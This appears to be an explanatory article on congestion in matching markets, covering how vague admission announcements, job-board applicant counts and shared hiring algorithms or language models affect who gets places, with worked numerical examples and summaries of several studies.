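School authorities often publish admission chances to encourage families to apply to more schools. Escobar and Montes (2025), in *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets*, show that telling everyone exactly how many places there are is never the best policy in their model. All schools in the model have more applicants than places. Looking into a school takes effort, so students choose how many to look into, then rank those schools by preference. Each school holds its own lottery, and deferred acceptance assigns the places.

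Suppose a school's value to a student is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, looking into a school costs 17.2, and nobody looks into more than two. One school is worth 50 on average. Of two schools, the better one is worth 66.7 and the other 33.3. In good years there are places for all 100 students, and in bad years for 94. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In a good year, everyone gets their first choice. A second school would add 16.7, which is less than it costs, so students look into one.
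2. In a bad year, a school rejects 6 per cent of its applicants if everyone lists one school. A second school is now also useful as a backup, and a student who looks into one while nobody else does gains 17.5. That is more than it costs.
3. Every student reasons the same way. Longer lists create no places, so six students still get nothing, but each school now rejects about 24 per cent of the students who apply to it.
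4. Because so many students lose their first choice, the second school raises the average value of a place by only 9.5, while everyone has paid 17.2 for it.

| Average value after costs | Everyone looks into one school | Everyone looks into two |
|---|---|---|
| Good year | 32.8 | 32.3 |
| Bad year | 29.8 | 22.1 |

Students would be better off in a bad year if they didn't know it was one. Suppose 80 years in 100 are bad. If the authority always announces the truth, students look into two schools in every bad year, and they average 24.2. If it never announces anything, they expect a bad year, look into two schools every year, and average 24.1.

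The authority can do better with a vaguer announcement. It says "places may be sufficient" in all 20 good years and 30 of the bad ones, and "places are short" in the other 50 bad years. Students who know this rule and hear the first message think there is a 60 per cent chance of a bad year. A second school is then worth just under 17.2 to them, so they look into one, and the average rises to 26.6. Escobar and Montes use the same step in their proof. They start from full disclosure, mix a few of the worst cases in with the best, and show that this always helps.

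The result depends on students settling on the outcome with the least searching. In the example, if they expected everyone else to look into two schools after the vague message, they would do so too. The proof also requires places for nearly everyone. In the example, there must be places for at least about 94 per cent of students, or about 99 per cent if students could look into three schools. With fewer places, some students might respond to bad news by giving up instead of searching more.

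Each school also has to hold a separate lottery. If each student has one lottery number for all schools, as in New York, and the schools are equally popular, a number too low for one school is too low for all of them. Longer lists then don't affect anyone else, and Escobar and Montes find that full disclosure is best.

The argument applies only where searching further leads families to schools that are already full. Chile's warnings to families worked partly because other schools had room. Escobar and Montes expect that benefit to run out as more families receive warnings and fill the empty places.

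In the same model, personal recommendations help. If students learn which school suits them best, they have less reason to search, they list fewer schools, and every school rejects fewer applicants. Telling students about a school they would rank last can have the opposite effect, because they add it to their lists as a backup with no downside and sometimes take a place from someone who wanted it more.

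### When everyone sees the same count

A count describes past applicants, so people who look at the same moment can all choose the same uncrowded job. Suppose the ten job seekers in the earlier example, who all have their best chance at job A, now see the number of applicants for each of the ten jobs and choose whatever looks best for themselves:

| When the job board updates the counts | Expected hires |
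|---|---|
| After every application | 3.15 |
| After every five applications | 2.37 |
| After all ten have applied | 1.00 |

If the board updates the counts after every application, the result is the informed outcome described earlier. If it updates them after every five, the first five applicants all see that A has no applicants and apply to it. The next five avoid A, but they choose among nine jobs that all show zero, so some of them apply to the same job.

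The Facebook experiments can't show how often this happens. Facebook made at most half of its users eligible for each experiment, so people who saw the labels could apply for vacancies with few applicants without most other users doing the same. Bhole and colleagues say that comparing individual users can't predict what would happen if everyone saw the labels, and suggest experiments that compare whole commuting zones. Some of the benefit would probably disappear, because part of it came from applying for the same vacancy sooner than others, which not everyone can do.

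There is some indirect evidence. In the Danish trial, the gains from vacancy information disappeared where most job seekers received advice, possibly because of crowding. In the restaurant simulation, when customers all avoided the previous evening's busy places, they crowded into the others.

### Informed job seekers still apply too often

Even when job seekers see an accurate, current count of applicants, they still ignore how their own applications affect others. In the ten-person example, this reduces hires by only 0.05, but the loss can be larger when applying and reading applications take time. Horton and Vasserman point out in *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications* that job seekers ignore the harm to other applicants and the employer's time, which leads to too many applications. They also ignore the employer's gain from a good hire, which has the opposite effect.

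*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) describes an experiment on about 46,000 job posts in an online labour market where job seekers could already see a post's age and roughly how many people had applied. For a random group of posts, the site stopped accepting applications after 50 applicants or five days, unless the employer clicked a button to reopen the post. The latest version of the study reports that this reduced the number of applicants by 11 per cent, with no discernible effect on the chance that the employer hired someone or on the quality of the match.

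Many of the applications that the cap prevented would therefore have added almost nothing to hiring, like the tenth application for job A, even though the people who would have sent them knew roughly how much competition they faced. Every group in the experiment had that information, so the experiment can't show how much worse crowding would have been without it. Applications across the whole market may also have fallen by less than 11 per cent, because people who found one post closed could apply to another that had no cap.

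## Employers that use the same ranking, and people who ask the same assistant

Employers can crowd around the same candidates too. A candidate can take only one job, so good candidates are a rivalrous opportunity for employers. Software that ranks applicants is a kind of recommender, and many employers buy it from the same few suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that in May 2023 more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used algorithms from one supplier, HireVue. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

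### Two firms and a better ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can make hiring worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own ranking or the algorithm's, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

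One version of the model makes the probability of a ranking proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and φ, which is above 1, measures accuracy. If φ is 2, each extra pair in the wrong order halves the probability.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Private rankings have φ = 2 and the shared ranking has φ = 2.2. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire:

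| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 it would get if neither used the ranking.

The shared ranking raises the average for the first firm to hire from 7.14 to 7.39, but lowers the second firm's from 5.27 to 5.00. The harm occurs when the first firm takes the middle candidate by mistake, leaving the best and the worst. The second firm would then choose the best candidate 76 per cent of the time with a private ranking, but only 69 per cent of the time with the shared one. A ranking that has put the wrong person first is less likely than an independent one to be right about the others.

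### When sharing does harm

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the first candidate in each is better on average than the second. This means that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's.
- The firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate.

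Suppose the algorithm starts out as accurate as the private rankings. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm does equally well with either ranking. By the second condition, the firm is then worse off than if both firms used private rankings. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms adopt it, although their hires are still worse on average than with private rankings.

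In the example, this happens only if the shared ranking's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better with its own ranking. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain.

The measured losses are also small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, average quality falls by about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, it falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other models of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, or a firm can do better by copying its rival.

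In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the model to any number of firms and rankings. They proved that if each firm chooses the ranking that is best for itself, the total value of the hires is at least half the best possible total. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

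The argument compares the firms' own choices with the plan that has the highest total value. If candidates worth at least half of that total have already gone to firms that hired earlier, the firms' own total must be at least half of it. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of it would still be available to the firms that hire them under the best plan. If each firm switched to the ranking it uses in that plan while the others kept theirs, the value of its hires, added up across firms, would be more than half of the best total. No firm can gain by switching, so the firms' current hires must be worth at least as much.

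### Who gains and who loses in a large market

Independent rankings have a larger advantage when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs. Each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus a random error, which is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm and independent if they don't. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and applicants take their favourite offer. The cut-off settles at the level that fills every job, so the same number of people find work in both cases.

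When firms share an algorithm, each applicant has one score, which is either high enough for every firm or too low for all of them. When firms score applicants independently, an applicant needs only one good score. An applicant's best score out of many is also a surprisingly accurate guide to their value, because almost everyone gets a lucky error somewhere. Peng and Garg prove that if large errors are rare enough, the firms together hire almost exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows.

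The table applies their formulas to 25 firms with jobs for half of the applicants. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and applicants differ in which firms they like.

| Applicant's true value | Any job, shared scores | Any job, independent scores | First choice, shared scores | First choice, independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
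| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 44% |

Firms make worse hires when they share a ranking, with an average value of 0.67 instead of 0.75. Weaker applicants gain, because some of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to stronger ones. Everyone who finds a job gets their first choice, because anyone with one offer has offers from every firm. Applicants whose value is 0.6 have a 60 per cent chance of getting their favourite job under a shared ranking, and are nearly certain to get a job somewhere under separate rankings.

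Sharing a score also removes the benefit of sending more applications. When employers score applicants independently, each application is another chance of a lucky error, which favours people who can send many.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue against the common fear that a shared algorithm will shut more people out of work, on the grounds that the number of jobs is fixed. They also doubt that human recruiters make independent errors in practice, because recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. In their simulations, independent rankings led to better hires than one ordinary shared ranking, but a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. They acknowledge that collecting every firm's information in one algorithm may be too expensive.

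The number of jobs filled stays the same only if firms move on to other candidates when their first choices are taken. Baek and colleagues studied firms that can interview only a limited number of people and must choose them at the same time. If two firms interview someone with a 0.9 chance of passing and the result would be the same at both, each has a 0.45 chance of hiring that person. Either firm would do better to interview someone with a 0.6 chance whom nobody else is interviewing. Firms that make this calculation spread out, sometimes skipping strong candidates for weaker ones. Total hires then come close to the best possible when there are many firms and each can interview few people. But firms need to know how many rivals are interviewing each candidate, and the hiring platform would have to tell them.

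### Rejected by one supplier's software

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees in that role from random people in its database. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. Pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, so someone who applied to several employers in that time was mostly judged on the same data.

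Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all of them. If decisions were independent and every position rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4 per cent of them, about 20 people, were rejected every time. Most applicants, 84 per cent, applied for only one position.

The researchers then had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant was accepted by at least 52 of them. When the researchers limited each person to models used for jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 per cent. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

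Some of this agreement may be justified. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so people rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable for all those jobs. For comparison, they used an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the companies' rejections were close to independent. But those researchers designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so even companies with identical standards might have shown little agreement.

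The records also end at the software's recommendation. They show that the same people were often turned down, but not whether employers competed for the same high scorers or left jobs unfilled.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers' judgements may not be independent even when the employers buy from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how more than 350 language models, the kind of software behind chat assistants, answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

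| Set of models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. The comparison with random answers somewhat overstates the similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

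Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, firms with the same job description each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits whom any careful recruiter would have rejected.

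They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job. As Peng and Garg predicted, when every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Firms made the best hires when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but in this test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The newest models dated from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

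### Asking the same assistant

People who ask the same chat assistant which job to apply for, which college to choose or what to buy are in the same position as firms that share a ranking. If the assistant names the same few options to everyone, its users will compete with each other. This could matter even if few people follow the advice. If an assistant tells 10,000 people about a scholarship with 50 places and 1 per cent apply as a result, the scholarship gets 100 extra applicants. Investments don't run out of places in the same way, but their price rises when many people try to buy at once.

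None of the studies described here measured how similar assistants' advice is across users, or whether it has crowded any job, college, product or investment. Kim and colleagues cite the closest evidence, which is about other kinds of output. Wenger and Kenett found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's responses do, and Wu and colleagues found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from. These findings make similar advice plausible, but users give different details about themselves, and many may ignore the answer.

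Researchers could test this by asking an assistant the same question on behalf of many invented users and counting how often each option appears. To find out whether the advice causes crowding, they would also need application records and a comparison group that did not get the advice.

### What an assistant cannot see

The school authority in New York knows how many seats each programme has, which programmes every student listed and who got in. Chiang and colleagues needed all of this to calculate their caps. The French employment service can predict how many people a firm will hire and later check who got a job there. A dating service has records of likes, matches and messages.

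A general assistant usually has only what the user tells it and what it can find in public sources. It might find last year's admission rate, but not how many people have applied this week. It normally has no access to what it has recommended to other users, and the company that runs it can't see what rival assistants recommend. It has no information about whether a user applied or got in unless the user comes back and says so.

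A few reported rejections wouldn't be enough to detect crowding, since the user might have been unsuitable. Baek and colleagues found a similar problem for employers. In their model, an employer would need hundreds of attempts to learn from its own results which of two groups of candidates it had a better chance of hiring from, given the competition.

An assistant built into a platform is better placed to reduce crowding because it can use the platform's data. Besbes and colleagues give the example of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which draws on the shop's catalogue and customers' behaviour. A general assistant without such data could still reduce crowding by choosing at random among options that seem about equally good for the user, much as the French email service drew its recommendations at random.

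### Whether personal details spread people out

An assistant may also cause less crowding than the source it replaces. A league table gives every reader the same order, while an assistant can take account of a student's grades, interests, budget and home town. Besbes and colleagues liken a public ranking to algorithmic monoculture, and personal advice to a market where each firm has its own ranking. They mention CollegeVine and Kollegio, which use AI to give students individual advice on college applications.

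The finding that personalised advice helps when places are scarce assumes that one person's fit with an option is unrelated to another's. An assistant that recommends the same three colleges to everyone who likes biology and wants to stay near home would spread people out much less. Many users may also give too few details for the assistant's answers to differ. Even detailed personal information doesn't help if there are few suitable options, as with the New York students whose only eligible programme was at Bronx Latin.
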